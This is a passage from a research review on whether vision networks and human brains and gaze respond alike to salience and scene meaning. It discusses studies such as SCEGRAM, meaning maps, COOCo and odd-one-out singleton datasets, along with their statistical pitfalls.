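Participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset kept looking at the centre of each photograph, and the visual cortex devotes far more tissue to the centre of gaze than to the surroundings. A red bus at the edge therefore affects relatively few voxels, although it changes the saliency map as much as one in the middle. ResNets do not enlarge the centre in this way. Weighting the saliency map by the amount of cortex devoted to each location would make the comparison fairer.

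Random noise and poor coverage of the edges tend to pull correlations towards zero, so they could hide a weak negative correlation but are unlikely to create the positive one in early visual cortex. Other properties that accompany salience in ordinary photographs could still explain that positive correlation, because the people in the scanner never saw the pasted distractors. The study therefore provides experimental evidence about how networks respond to altered images, but only correlational evidence about the brain.

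### Why 1,505 layers are not 1,505 observations

Opiełka and colleagues also investigated whether networks that encode meaning strongly are more like the brain. They scored each of 1,505 network layers separately on how well it matched the brain, the captions and the saliency maps. Across the layers, brain scores correlated at 0.83 with caption scores and at 0.64 with saliency scores. They concluded that encoding meaning is a key factor in making networks resemble human vision.

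Meaning by itself accounts for 69% of the variation in the brain scores, and salience by itself accounts for 41% (the squares of their correlations with those scores). These shares add up to 110%, so they must overlap, which means layers that match the captions better must also tend to match the saliency maps better.

The result for salience depends heavily on how much the caption and salience scores overlap. If their correlation were 0.3, the partial correlation between salience and the brain, after removing the influence of meaning, would be 0.73. If it were 0.75, the partial correlation would be only 0.05. In the same two cases, the partial correlation for meaning would be 0.87 and 0.69. The link with meaning is therefore fairly secure as a description of these layers, but salience may contribute a great deal or almost nothing.

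It is harder to say how much evidence 1,505 layers provide, because layers from the same network are not independent. Each layer computes its activations from those of earlier layers. In a ResNet, each block adds its result to a copy of its input, so neighbouring layers often have very similar representations. In the extreme case, if researchers entered every layer ten times, the correlations would stay exactly the same, but a standard significance test would treat the 15,050 rows as ten times as many independent observations.

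*Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared brain responses to photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset with 14 language models' responses to captions of those photographs. How well a model's first layer matched the brain predicted how well its later layers did, with a correlation of 0.97. Once the first layer's score is known, the later layers' scores therefore add little information about how the models differ.

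Another problem is that depth can produce a high correlation even when encoding meaning better does not make one network more brain-like than another. The invented scores below show how this happens.

| Network and layer | Match with captions | Match with the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Network A, early | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Network A, middle | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Network A, late | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Network B, early | 0.2 | 0.1 |
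| Network B, middle | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Network B, late | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The correlation across these six layers is 0.85, slightly higher than the 0.83 in the study. It arises because both scores rise with depth in each network. Network B encodes meaning more strongly than network A at every stage but matches the brain no better, so the correlation doesn't show that training a network to encode more meaning will make it more like the brain.

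Researchers can separate these two relationships by fitting a model that allows each network its own average and its own slope. They can also calculate one score per network, such as its best layer's score, and check whether the networks that match captions better also match the brain better. To estimate uncertainty, they should resample whole networks instead of individual layers. Networks that share a design or a training set are not fully independent either, so two sizes of ResNet trained on ImageNet should count as closely related.

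### Does training on language make networks more like the brain?

Training on captions should bring networks closer to the brain if encoding meaning makes them more brain-like and CLIP strengthens this encoding. Early results supported this prediction. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which CLIP predicted activity in high-level visual cortex more accurately than networks trained without language. But CLIP had also learned from far more images, so researchers disagree over how much of its advantage comes from language.

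Opiełka and colleagues still emphasise language after including a control network trained on 940 million images, more than twice CLIP's 400 million. Such a control can help rule out the number of images as an explanation, but not their variety, because a larger collection may still contain fewer kinds of scene or a different mixture of objects.

The content of the training images seems to matter more than their number. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* reports that, in a large study, moving from the usual version of ImageNet to the much larger ImageNet-21k did not significantly improve networks' match with the human brain. Networks trained on ImageNet's photographs of objects matched it much better than networks trained only on places or faces.

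The fairest comparison is between networks trained with and without language on the same images. Wang and colleagues made this comparison in 2023, using the YFCC15M collection, and found that CLIP's advantage shrank. *Language modulates vision* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the remaining advantage was mainly in brain areas that respond to bodies and faces.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless argue that language makes a difference. They compared three networks that they describe as having identical architectures: a ResNet-50 trained on category labels, CLIP, and MoCo, which learns from images alone by giving altered versions of the same photograph similar representations. They used RSA to compare each network's final pooling layer with fMRI recordings of the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that is important for recognising objects.

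The recordings came from four experiments. In two, people named pictures of 95 objects: 26 hearing people spoke the names, and 32 people who had been deaf from an early age signed them. In the third, 33 people judged the usual colour of 14 fruits and vegetables from grey pictures. In the fourth, which came from a public dataset, three people viewed photographs of 720 kinds of object.

The researchers calculated how well CLIP matched the brain after removing what CLIP shared with the other two networks. In all four experiments, CLIP still explained some of the brain's responses, mostly in the left hemisphere, where most people's language areas are. On a scale from −1 (entirely right) to 1 (entirely left), the three group results ranged from 0.64 to 0.68. The deaf and hearing groups did not differ noticeably, so the effect does not seem to depend on experience with spoken language.

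The researchers then examined 33 stroke patients. In patients with more damage to the connection between this visual region and the left angular gyrus, a language area, CLIP matched the visual region less well and MoCo matched it better. A larger training set does not obviously explain why CLIP's advantage is on the left side of the brain or depends on a connection to a language area.

This is the best evidence that language itself matters, but there is another possible explanation. Captions describe relations that people also learn without language, such as that a hand can hold a hammer, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP might match the brain because it captures these relations. The stroke study is also correlational. Strokes rarely damage a single connection, so patients with more damage to the connection studied may differ from the others in ways that also affect vision.

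Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, controlled the training more tightly. They trained one ViT with CLIP and another with DINO, which learns from images alone, on the same 10 million images for the same number of passes. A simple classifier trained on each network's representations was about equally accurate on ImageNet, at 65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO. In telling car models apart, it was 74.7% accurate for CLIP and 54.1% for DINO, so training with captions helped the network separate categories that look alike.

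The researchers then looked for pairs of images that one network represented as very similar and the other did not. Pairs that only CLIP represented as similar tended to show the same kind of object or contain the same written text, while pairs that only DINO represented as similar tended to share colours or visual style. The difference looks larger here than it would for typical images, because the researchers selected the pairs on which the networks disagreed most, but the amount and variety of training images cannot explain the difference.

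This supports the finding that CLIP strengthens the encoding of meaning, but it is much weaker evidence about salience. Two photographs taken at sunset may both be strongly orange even though nothing in either stands out from its surroundings, so a network can be sensitive to colour without being sensitive to salience. Liu and colleagues also compared CLIP with a network that learned without labels, while Opiełka and colleagues compared it with networks that learned from labels. Category labels are a limited form of language, so the two comparisons do not isolate the same thing.

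*The perceptual primacy of feeling* also compares networks trained on the same images, nine in all, combining three sizes of ViT with three training methods. Networks that learned from images alone predicted people's emotional responses to pictures significantly worse than those that also used language. However, this result concerns emotional ratings rather than brain recordings, and people may draw on verbal knowledge when they rate pictures.

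Some of the strongest evidence for a link between language and the visual cortex comes from language models trained only on text. Bavaresco and colleagues gave such models descriptions of 906 photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset. The best descriptions predicted the responses of areas selective for faces, bodies and places almost as well as vision networks did, and matched the distances between responses about as well as those networks did. The researchers also included versions of a ResNet-50 and a ViT trained on images alone, on labels and on captions.

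People's judgements produce similar results. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* modelled brain responses from the Natural Scenes Dataset using people's judgements of how similar scenes are. Judgements of the photographs reached a peak correlation of 0.363 with brain responses, and judgements of sentences reached 0.353, in much the same mid-level and high-level visual areas. Language models and people's judgements of sentences both match these areas well, so it is unsurprising that network layers that match captions also tend to match the brain.

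But the correlation of 0.83 may mostly reflect which objects are in the picture, with little contribution from the relations between them. *Letting the neural code speak* cites a 2025 finding that the predictions of language models depend almost entirely on nouns. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* concludes that most of the match between language models and the visual cortex reflects the meanings of individual words rather than how sentences combine them. If so, "a dog chasing a man" and "a man chasing a dog" would fit the brain's responses about equally well.

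Caption quality also matters. COCO's captions average only 11 words, and when Bavaresco and colleagues used one per photograph, the captions predicted brain responses less well than any of five sets of machine-written descriptions. Averaging all five human captions, as Opiełka and colleagues did, raised their performance to a comparable level. The choice of language model had a more consistent effect than the choice of caption, and recent models designed to represent the meaning of whole passages performed best. Opiełka and colleagues used an older sentence encoder, so they may have underestimated how closely some layers and brain areas follow meaning.

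Timing can separate influences that fMRI blends together. *The time course of visuo-semantic representations in the human brain* used scalp electrodes to track brain activity millisecond by millisecond. Vision networks and language models complemented each other in predicting the responses, which had an earlier stage tied to perception and a later one tied to meaning. Similar recordings of people viewing the pasted distractors could show whether salience has a brief early effect that later processing reduces.

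Nobody appears to have repeated the distractor experiment with newer image networks such as DINOv2 or SigLIP, a variant of CLIP with a different training objective. The 2025 study of brain organisation did compare 17 vision transformers, including DINOv2 and CLIP models, with the Natural Scenes Dataset, but it examined how well they matched the brain, not how they responded to salience. Liu and colleagues trained a CLIP network and a DINO network with the same design and training images, which would make the pair especially useful for a replication. If a semantic distractor affected the CLIP network more than the DINO network, the difference would have to come from the training method. A matching pair of ResNets would allow the same test for the suppression of salience.

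## Replacing one object in an otherwise unchanged scene

Replacing a single object changes a photograph much less than pasting in another photograph, which adds new edges, new lighting and a second scene. For example, two photographs might show the same bathroom sink, tiles and light, with a hairbrush on the sink in one and a shoe in the same place in the other. Only the photograph with the shoe is odd. A network that detects the oddity should respond differently to the two photographs, by more than the shoe's colour and contrast can explain.

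### How SCEGRAM balances its objects

Öhlschläger and Võ (2017) built the image set SCEGRAM this way. They photographed each scene once with an object that fits and once with an object that does not, so the swap itself needed no digital editing. Pedziwiatr and colleagues used both versions of 36 of these scenes. For each scene, they drew a box around each of the two objects and called the combined area the critical region. The two versions do not differ outside this region.

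A shoe and a hairbrush differ in colour, shape and size as well as in how well they suit a bathroom, so no single pair isolates meaning. SCEGRAM therefore shows each object both in a scene where it fits and in one where it doesn't. The shoe that is odd on the sink might be ordinary in a hallway. The fitting and unfitting versions contain the same objects overall, so differences in the objects' own properties should cancel when results are averaged over all the scenes. Among the 36 scenes, the boxes around the unfitting objects were on average 1,562 pixels larger, which is under half a percent of the picture, and a statistical test favoured no difference in size.

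An object's salience depends partly on its surroundings, so balancing the objects does not necessarily balance their salience. The brightness values in the table are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10, and contrast is the difference in brightness between an object and the surface behind it.

| | White sink (brightness 9) | Dark hallway floor (brightness 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Pale hairbrush (brightness 8) | Fits, contrast 1 | Does not fit, contrast 6 |
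| Dark shoe (brightness 3) | Does not fit, contrast 6 | Fits, contrast 1 |

Each object appears once in a scene where it fits and once in a scene where it doesn't, but objects have six times the contrast in the scenes where they don't fit. Researchers therefore need to compare the salience of the critical regions in the finished photographs.

Even when salience matches on average, it can differ within every pair. Suppose the unfitting object is more salient by 3 units in half of the scenes and less salient by 3 units in the other half. These differences cancel out in the average of a signed measure, such as the change in the number of fixations on the object. They don't cancel out in the distance between two sets of activations, because a distance is never negative. A layer that responds only to salience would shift by 3 units in every scene, which a researcher could mistake for a response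 to meaning.

A third version of each scene would solve the problem. If another fitting object, such as a soap dish, replaces the hairbrush, the effect of poor fit on a layer is

distance(hairbrush, shoe) − distance(hairbrush, soap dish).

The subtraction removes the effect that any object swap would have, if the shoe and the soap dish differ in salience from the hairbrush by similar amounts.

### Gaze follows the unfitting object, but the maps do not

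In the experiment by Pedziwiatr and colleagues, 20 people looked at all 72 photographs for seven seconds each, with no task except to look carefully. The researchers turned the fixations on each photograph into a smooth map. They made two more maps of each photograph, one from DeepGaze II, which predicts gaze from object-recognition features, and one from people's ratings of isolated patches (the meaning map). They adjusted all three maps to the same distribution of values and averaged each map's values over the critical region.

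People looked more at the region when it held an object that did not fit the scene (*t* = 6.22, *p* < 0.001). DeepGaze II's values did not change (*t* = 0.09, *p* = 1.0), and the meaning maps' values fell slightly but not significantly (*t* = 1.60, *p* = 0.60). The difference in how people and the two kinds of map responded to the swap (the interaction) accounted for only about 2.6% of the total variation, because scenes differed far more from one another than between their two versions.

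*Semantic object-scene inconsistencies affect eye movements, but not in the way predicted* (Pedziwiatr, Kümmerer and colleagues, 2022) reanalyses the same recordings and makes the change in gaze easier to judge. On maps that run from 0 to 1, the average value in the critical region rose by 0.09 when the object did not fit. The standard deviation of this change across scenes was 0.12, so the effect was fairly large, but some scenes showed little or none of it.

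People made 6% fewer fixations on the photographs with unfitting objects, so more looking in general cannot explain the rise. Each person saw both versions of every scene in random order. Someone who had already seen the shoe might look at the sink again when it held only a hairbrush, which would make the measured effect smaller. Viewers took 5.0 fixations on average to reach an unfitting object and 6.0 to reach a fitting one, which suggests they sometimes noticed the misfit in their peripheral vision, though not immediately.

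DeepGaze II's result is also some evidence that the unfitting objects were not much more conspicuous on average. The model responds to contrast as well as to objects, so much more conspicuous objects would probably have raised its values.

But the result is only weak evidence about whether the layers of VGG-19, the recognition network inside DeepGaze II, encode how well an object fits its scene. The training data for DeepGaze II's readout did not include how people look at out-of-place objects, so the layers could contain information about fit that the readout never learned to use. A linear probe on VGG-19's activations, trained on some objects and scenes and tested on others, would test this more directly.

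### The dispute over meaning maps

Pedziwiatr and colleagues concluded that meaning maps probably measure complex visual features that tend to accompany meaning, rather than meaning itself. Further evidence came from the photographs without unfitting objects, where DeepGaze II's predictions had a median correlation of 0.83 with the fixation maps, compared with 0.77 for the meaning maps. DeepGaze II also accounted for more of the variation that only one of the two measures could explain.

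Henderson, Hayes and colleagues (2021), who developed meaning maps, rejected this conclusion in *Meaning maps capture the density of local semantic features in scenes*. They said they had left context out on purpose, because they wanted to map how much meaning each small area contains on its own and compare it with a saliency map on equal terms. Such a map also misses the extra meaning that water has for a thirsty person or a spider has for someone who fears spiders, but they saw no reason to infer from these gaps that it contains no meaning.

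They added that two measures can miss the same thing for different reasons, so a shared failure does not make meaning maps equivalent to DeepGaze II. They also noted that the maps changed when raters instead judged whether the same patches showed something a person could grasp. Because the pixels were identical, raters who judged only visual features would have had no reason to change their answers.

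In *There is no evidence that Meaning Maps capture semantic information*, Pedziwiatr, Kümmerer and colleagues (2021) replied that nobody had yet shown meaning maps to contain anything relevant to gaze beyond high-level visual features. They denied having claimed that the maps capture no meaning, and conceded that their original paper's title could have been more nuanced. They objected to the reasoning behind the maps. Meaning maps had predicted fixations better than GBVS, a simple contrast model, and from this Henderson and Hayes had argued in 2017 that meaning guides attention. DeepGaze II predicted fixations better than meaning maps did, so the same reasoning would show that visual features guide attention and meaning does not. Pedziwiatr and colleagues rejected that conclusion too, because their own viewers had responded to objects that did not fit the scene.

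They also questioned whether the maps exclude context. The patches have a fixed size, so a single patch can show both the shoe and the sink beneath it if the objects are small enough. Raters could also follow their instructions and still rely on visual features, because those features often make an object recognisable.

Hayes and Henderson (2022) then tested the maps by removing meaning from part of a scene, in *Meaning maps detect the removal of local semantic scene content*. In each of 40 photographs, they warped one circular region, covering 4.2% of the picture, until its contents were unrecognisable, using a method meant to preserve basic visual properties. Then 164 people rated patches from the altered photographs.

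In the warped regions, meaning-map values fell by about 1.5 standard deviations, while values from three gaze-predicting networks (DeepGaze II, MSI-Net and SAM-ResNet) rose by roughly 0.2 to 0.35. These opposite changes are good evidence that meaning maps and the networks measure different things.

The size of the fall is less certain, because the researchers chose the regions partly for their high original ratings. Some of those ratings would have been high by chance, so new ratings of the unaltered regions would probably have been somewhat lower too. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall, but rating the unaltered regions again would show how much it contributed. The warping also destroys the shapes that make objects recognisable, so the experiment cannot show whether the ratings measure meaning or how easy something is to recognise.

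### When raters can see the whole scene

If meaning maps miss whether an object fits its scene because raters see only isolated patches, showing raters the whole scene might solve the problem. Peacock and colleagues introduced maps made this way, called "contextualised" maps, in 2019, and Pedziwiatr and colleagues later tested them on the 36 SCEGRAM scenes. In that test, 162 people saw each patch beside the complete photograph and rated it on a six-point scale. Nobody saw both versions of a scene, because that would have revealed the purpose of the study.

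The contextualised maps did not rise at the unfitting objects either. Their average change was −0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across the 36 scenes. This gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.06 to 0, well below the 0.09 rise in the fixation maps. The maps built only from the smaller patches fell significantly, by 0.08.

Because this fall was unexpected, the researchers ran a larger experiment with patches that contained the whole object. They recruited 140 raters and kept the 122 whose answers agreed reasonably well with other people's. On average, these raters scored unfitting objects 0.21 points lower than fitting ones on the six-point scale, with a confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.28. Including the other 18 raters barely changed the result.

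The raters agreed fairly well about objects that fit the scene, but less about those that didn't. The instructions may explain this, because raters had to judge how "informative or recognizable" each patch was. A shoe on a sink may be informative because it is unexpected, but hard to recognise for the same reason. Pedziwiatr and colleagues suggest that raters who believed they were looking at crime scenes might have given the shoe a high score.

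Researchers building a controlled image set therefore can't rely on meaning maps to check whether a swap changed a scene's meaning. They would find little change, or a small fall, in scenes where the swap clearly affected viewers. Asking people directly how well the object fits the scene would be a better check, but it would still measure only one kind of meaning, since a burning candle and an unlit one may fit a dinner table equally well.

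### Swapping objects by degree of fit

SCEGRAM's objects either fit their scenes or don't, and photographing real scenes limits the size of the set. For *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) instead used inpainting, in which a program erases part of a picture and generates new content to fill the gap. They started with 2,241 COCO photographs that contained no people or animals, and used a classifier to label each one's scene type, such as "cubicle office". They then chose replacement objects of similar real-world size whose names were close to, moderately far from or very far from the scene's label, measured by cosine similarity between word embeddings.

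The researchers asked six vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images, to name the object in a marked region. An answer counted as correct if its embedding was close enough to that of the right label, so "SUV" was acceptable for a car. The table gives the number of images in the finished set and the models' approximate average accuracy when the object itself was clear.

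| Object in the marked region | Images | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original object | 1,862 | 0.8 |
| Generated object of the same category | 1,848 | 0.8 |
| Different object, close fit | 1,771 | 0.5 |
| Different object, moderate fit | 5,572 | 0.4 |
| Different object, poor fit | 5,480 | 0.4 |

The control with a generated object of the same category shows that inpainting by itself did not make objects harder to name. Most of the fall in accuracy, from 0.8 to 0.5, happened when a different object that suited the scene replaced the original. Poorer fit lowered accuracy by only about 0.1 more. The replacement objects may have been less common, or harder to name, than the originals. Placing each object both in scenes where it fits and in scenes where it doesn't, as SCEGRAM does, would separate the difficulty of the object from the effect of the scene.

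Merlo and colleagues also covered either the object or its surroundings with random noise. When moderate noise covered the object, accuracy fell to about 0.5 for the original object and for generated objects of the same category, but to almost zero for all the others. The models could apparently guess from the rest of an office that the hidden object was a laptop, which was wrong when it was actually a piece of ham.

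Noise in the surroundings, by contrast, made objects easier to name. Moderate noise helped more than heavy noise for most objects, but objects that fitted poorly benefited most from heavy noise. Merlo and colleagues conclude that the scene distracts viewers when an object doesn't belong in it. Part of the benefit could also come from salience, because a clear object stands out more when surrounded by noise. Salience alone does not easily explain why heavy noise was best only for the poorly fitting objects, so their conclusion is plausible. However, adding noise changes both salience and meaning, so this test does not separate them.

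### Attention to unfitting objects, layer by layer

To see how one model processed these images, Merlo and colleagues examined LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, the smallest of the six. At each layer, a transformer assigns attention weights that determine how much information one token takes from each of the others. The researchers recorded the weights on the image tokens at the moment when the model named the object, and calculated

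*r* = attention to the object / attention to the rest of the image.

This ratio was highest between layers 7 and 15. It was greatest for objects that fitted poorly, followed by those with moderate and close fit, then generated objects of the original category, and finally the original objects. The model also attended more to objects it named correctly, but poorly fitting objects attracted extra attention even when it named them incorrectly.

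The small difference between the original objects and generated ones of the same category suggests that inpainting leaves traces that attract attention. The models also matched generated objects to the correct label slightly better than originals, either because of these traces or because the program draws unusually typical examples. All the replacement objects came from the same program, so the mere presence of traces cannot explain why poorly fitting objects attracted the most attention. But the program might draw a ham on a desk less convincingly than a stapler, in which case objects that fit worse would also have more traces.

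To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis on VISIONS, a set of 1,136 photographs of real indoor scenes made without inpainting. Objects that did not fit the scene again attracted more attention. This is good evidence that image editing did not cause the main pattern, although it comes from a single model.

Merlo and colleagues also report that attention follows a U-shape, with objects that fit very closely attracting more attention than those that fit moderately closely. They compare this with eye-tracking research in which people looked most at highly expected and highly unexpected objects. The right-hand side of the U is shallow. With fit scaled from 0 to 1, their fitted curve for COOCo reaches its minimum at 0.76. Based on their reported coefficients, the ratio falls by about 0.12 between the worst fit and this minimum, then rises by only about 0.01. For VISIONS, it falls by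 about 0.19 and rises by about 0.05. A curve of this form can turn upwards at the end even if attention merely levels off, so the evidence for a decline is much stronger than the evidence for a U.

These findings concern the layers that generate text, which receive the image after a separate vision network has processed it. They do not show which layer of the vision network, if any, first detects that an object is out of place. The attention weights also do not show that the model used the extra information. Researchers could test that by blocking attention to the object in layers 7 to 15 and checking whether the answer changes.

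### The same objects with a different role

A system could detect that a shoe on a sink is odd just by knowing which objects usually occur together. Other changes can alter a scene's meaning while leaving every object in a plausible place. Murlidaran and Eckstein illustrate this with a photograph of someone replacing the batteries in a remote control. The most salient object is a sheet of blue paper, and the region with the highest meaning rating is a pair of sunglasses, but viewers need to see the remote control to understand what is happening.

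The researchers applied this distinction in 18 pairs of scenes, which they made by moving or replacing an object or changing a person's posture. In one pair, a projector is important to what is happening in the first picture, and some clothes are important in the second. Both objects appear in both pictures, so their own colour, shape and category cannot explain why people look at each object more in one picture than in the other. The researchers called these Winograd images, after pairs of sentences in which changing a single word alters the meaning of the whole.

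Two hundred people took part, in four groups of 50. One group simply looked at the scenes, another described them, a third searched for an object, and the last counted objects. Each person saw only one picture from each pair, so 25 people in each group viewed each picture. The main analysis left out fixations on people, since the people in a scene mattered in both versions.

When viewers had no task, they looked at different places in the two versions of a scene. The maps from GBVS, DeepGaze II and the meaning-map method were significantly more alike across the versions than maps of where viewers looked, so none of the three methods captured the change in the scene's meaning.

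That comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap between people and models. Fixation maps from only 25 viewers contain random variation, which makes any two of them less alike, while GBVS and DeepGaze II always give the same output for the same picture. The counting task is a fairer comparison because it had the same number of viewers. People counting objects agreed with one another less than people viewing freely did (correlations of 0.38 and 0.45), yet their maps changed less between the two versions. Random variation therefore cannot explain why the free viewers' maps changed so much.

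People often look where someone in a picture is looking or reaching, which might explain the result even if viewers didn't understand the scene. Murlidaran and Eckstein asked another 25 people which object the person in each scene seemed to be holding or looking at. In 20 of the 36 pictures, the object they picked was not the one that mattered most to the scene, and viewers still preferred the more important object.

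In a further experiment, two groups of 15 people kept their eyes on either an important or an unimportant object while a scene appeared for half a second. Those who looked at the important object described the scene more accurately. This suggests that looking at important objects helps people understand a scene, and doesn't only happen after they have understood it.

Researchers could use the pairs to test whether a vision network encodes the relations between objects. If an edit only moves an object, a layer that represents only which objects are present should respond almost identically to the two pictures. Any edit will change some activations, though, so the test would also need edits of similar size that don't change the interpretation, such as moving an object not involved in the action.

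### Measuring importance by removing an object

Murlidaran and Eckstein removed objects from a scene one at a time to decide which ones mattered. People described the complete scene and each version with an object missing, and other people rated how similar the descriptions were. If removing a remote control changed the description greatly, for example, the remote control counted as important. The researchers combined these scores into a scene-understanding map, in which each object has a peak whose height depends on the object's importance.

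Across the 18 pairs, these maps changed about as much as people's gaze did. They predicted the full distribution of fixations about as accurately as DeepGaze II and meaning maps, but were better at identifying the object that people looked at most. Unlike a meaning map, the method measures an object's contribution to the whole scene, so an object's score can change even if the object stays the same.

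Collecting and rating the descriptions takes a lot of work, but language models can do part of it. Similarity scores calculated from the embeddings of two large language models correlated with people's ratings at 0.70 and 0.72, close to the average correlation of 0.75 between one person's ratings and another's.

Removing objects one at a time is a simple way to compare models with people. Researchers can measure how much each removal changes a network's representation or description, then check whether the largest changes come from removing the objects that matter most to people. They need to control carefully for object size, because erasing a sofa alters far more pixels than erasing a remote control. How the gap is filled also matters, because an inpainting program may replace the sofa with a plausible armchair instead of empty floor.

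Removing objects one at a time can also miss what they convey together. If two packed suitcases by a door show that a family is about to travel, removing either one may leave the description unchanged. Each suitcase would then receive a low score, even though removing both would change what the scene appears to be about. Researchers can detect this by also removing pairs of objects, but ten objects form 45 pairs, so the number of images and descriptions grows quickly.

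## Making an item stand out without changing its category

Salience is easier to change on its own than meaning, because removing an object from a scene usually changes both what the picture means and what stands out in it. One red apple in a crate of green ones stands out, but the crate still contains only apples. The red apple is a singleton, the one item that differs from otherwise similar ones. If a layer of a vision network responds more strongly to it than to the other apples, the category "apple" cannot be the reason.

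A layer that responds more strongly to one red apple among green ones could be responding to the colour red instead of to salience. A reversed picture, with one green apple among red ones, separates the two. Suppose the layer's response to an apple rises by 3 if the apple is red and by 1 if it is the singleton, the only apple of its colour. In the first picture, the response is 4 for the singleton and 0 for the others, a difference of 4. In the reversed picture, it is 1 for the singleton and 3 for the others, a difference of −2. Averaging the two differences cancels the effect of redness and leaves 1, the effect of being the singleton. The same swap works for size, with one large item among small ones and then one small item among large ones.

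### Singletons in artificial arrays

The simplest singletons appear in artificial displays with no recognisable scene. In *SID4VAM*, Berga, Fdez-Vidal and colleagues created 230 such images with 15 types of pattern. Ten types are search displays, most of which contain one item that differs from the rest in a property such as colour, brightness, orientation or size. The other five test related effects, such as the salience of a patch of bars tilted differently from the bars around it. Within each type, the contrast between the salient region and the rest of the image varies in seven steps, from hard to see to obvious, so researchers can check whether a response grows with contrast as well as whether it is present.

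The researchers recorded the eye movements of 34 people, who had to find the odd item in the search displays but viewed the other five types freely. Fixations on the search displays therefore reflect the instruction as well as salience.

Berga and colleagues then tested how well saliency models predicted these fixations, using a score where chance is 0.5 and favouring the centre of the image gives no advantage. A map of people's own fixations scored 0.86. Among the models, AWS scored 0.67, the 1998 model by Itti, Koch and Niebur 0.61, DeepGaze II 0.60 and ICF 0.56. On the everyday scenes that Pedziwiatr and colleagues used, DeepGaze II had done slightly better than AWS. DeepGaze II's response to the salient region of the artificial patterns still rose with contrast, much as people's fixations did, so it seems to detect the odd item but give it too little weight.

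The best models, which scored about 0.71, represent an image as a sum of waves. In a regular grid of identical items, a few of these waves are very strong. The models typically even out the waves' strengths, which weakens the repeated pattern and leaves whatever breaks it. This suits them to regular arrays, so their success here may not carry over to photographs.

*Do Saliency Models Detect Odd-One-Out Targets?* (Kotseruba, Wloka and colleagues, 2020) presents P3, a larger set of 2,514 arrays. Each has 49 items in a seven-by-seven grid, one of which differs in colour (810 arrays), orientation (864) or size (840). The odd item's position is random, so a preference for the centre does not help. The researchers also shifted every item slightly to stop viewers from seeing the items as grouped.

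Kotseruba and colleagues measured how quickly a model finds the singleton by checking whether the highest point of the model's saliency map lay on or near it. If it did not, they blanked out a circle around that point and checked the next highest. Within 100 steps, three models not based on deep networks found over 90% of the singletons, and DeepGaze II found close to 90%. Within 25 steps, most models missed more than half. Picking 25 of the 49 items at random, without repeats, would find the singleton 51% of the time, so most models did no better than chance.

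When the researchers applied the same procedure to maps of where people had looked, it found 98% of the singletons in an average of 13 steps. The comparison is only approximate because those maps came from 51 patterns in another collection, and the steps are not counts of eye movements.

The researchers also compared the average salience of the singleton, *S*ₜ, with that of the other items, *S*ₒ:

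index = (*S*ₜ − *S*ₒ) / (*S*ₜ + *S*ₒ).

The index runs from −1, when only the other items have any salience, to 1, when only the singleton does. Two models found even small differences in hue within about ten steps. Scores for differences in orientation were almost ten times lower than for colour. ICF, which predicts gaze from simple contrast, had a negative index for singletons that differed in size, however large or small they were, so it gave them less salience on average than their neighbours. Averaging may exaggerate this for large items, because a plain disc has contrast only at its edge, which makes up a smaller share of a larger disc. Even so, ICF is a doubtful measure of salience for image sets in which objects differ in size.

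### The odd one out in photographs

Arrays of bars and discs are unlike the images most vision networks train on, so Kotseruba and colleagues collected a second set, O3. It has 2,001 photographs, each showing a group of similar objects with one that stands out. The objects are of nearly 400 kinds, including flowers, sweets, eggs, tiles and birds. In half of the photographs, the one that stands out has at least ten others around it.

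Colour is the most common difference in the set. The singleton differs only in colour in 37% of the photographs, and in colour and at least one other feature in another 47%. Counting overlaps between features, 33% of singletons differ in texture, 26% in shape, 19% in size and 8% in orientation.

O3 controls meaning less strictly than P3. The singleton usually, but not always, belongs to the same category as the other objects. Even when it does, the difference may carry meaning, as with a cracked egg among whole ones. Captions might also mention the odd colour, so a caption-based measure could detect a change even though the category stays the same. Researchers who need constant meaning could keep only photographs in which the singleton differs in colour or size alone, and check that people use the same noun for it and its neighbours.

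Kotseruba and colleagues scored each photograph by dividing the highest salience value on the singleton by the highest value on the other objects. A ratio above 1 means the singleton stands out most. They compared 12 classical models, which mostly compute salience from hand-designed features, with 8 deep-learning models. The ratio was above 1 in 55% of the photographs for the classical models and 45% for the deep models. The average ratio was below 1 for 80% of the singletons that did not differ in colour from the other objects, and for 30% of those that did.

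Kotseruba and colleagues conclude that several classical models beat the convolutional ones on average, but the evidence for this is clear only on the arrays and weaker on the photographs. Deep models gave the singleton more than twice the salience of its neighbours in 15% of photographs, compared with 10% for classical models. A convolutional network, SAM-ResNet, also had the best average ratio, 1.40, although it came second to last on the arrays. The researchers suggest that its learned preference for the centre hurts it on the arrays and helps it on photographs, because photographers tend to put the odd object near the middle. Cropping each photograph so that the singleton lies off-centre would test this.

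Networks might miss singletons because their training data contain so few. Kotseruba and colleagues found only 33 odd-one-out photographs among the 20,000 images of SALICON, a mouse-movement dataset, and only 3 among the 1,003 in another popular set. They retrained two networks with singleton images added to the training data, using the outline of each singleton in place of recorded fixations.

The researchers added 1,553 arrays, 1,200 photographs from O3, or both to the 10,000 ordinary photographs used to train the first network, MLNet. MLNet found 46% of the singletons in new arrays before the change, 45% with arrays added and 46% with O3 photographs added. Training it on arrays alone gave 44% and ruined its predictions for ordinary scenes. The second network found 68% before the change, 64% with arrays added and 72% with O3 photographs added. Training on O3 alone raised the average ratio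 for new O3 photographs from 0.92 to 1.01 in MLNet and from 0.88 to 1.05 in the second network.

This is fairly good evidence that adding examples does not easily fix the problem, at least in networks that start from object-recognition features. It does not show that convolutional networks cannot learn to find singletons, because the researchers retrained only two networks, and they retrained the second with just 100 extra arrays and 76 extra photographs.

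### Heads, text and singletons inside one network

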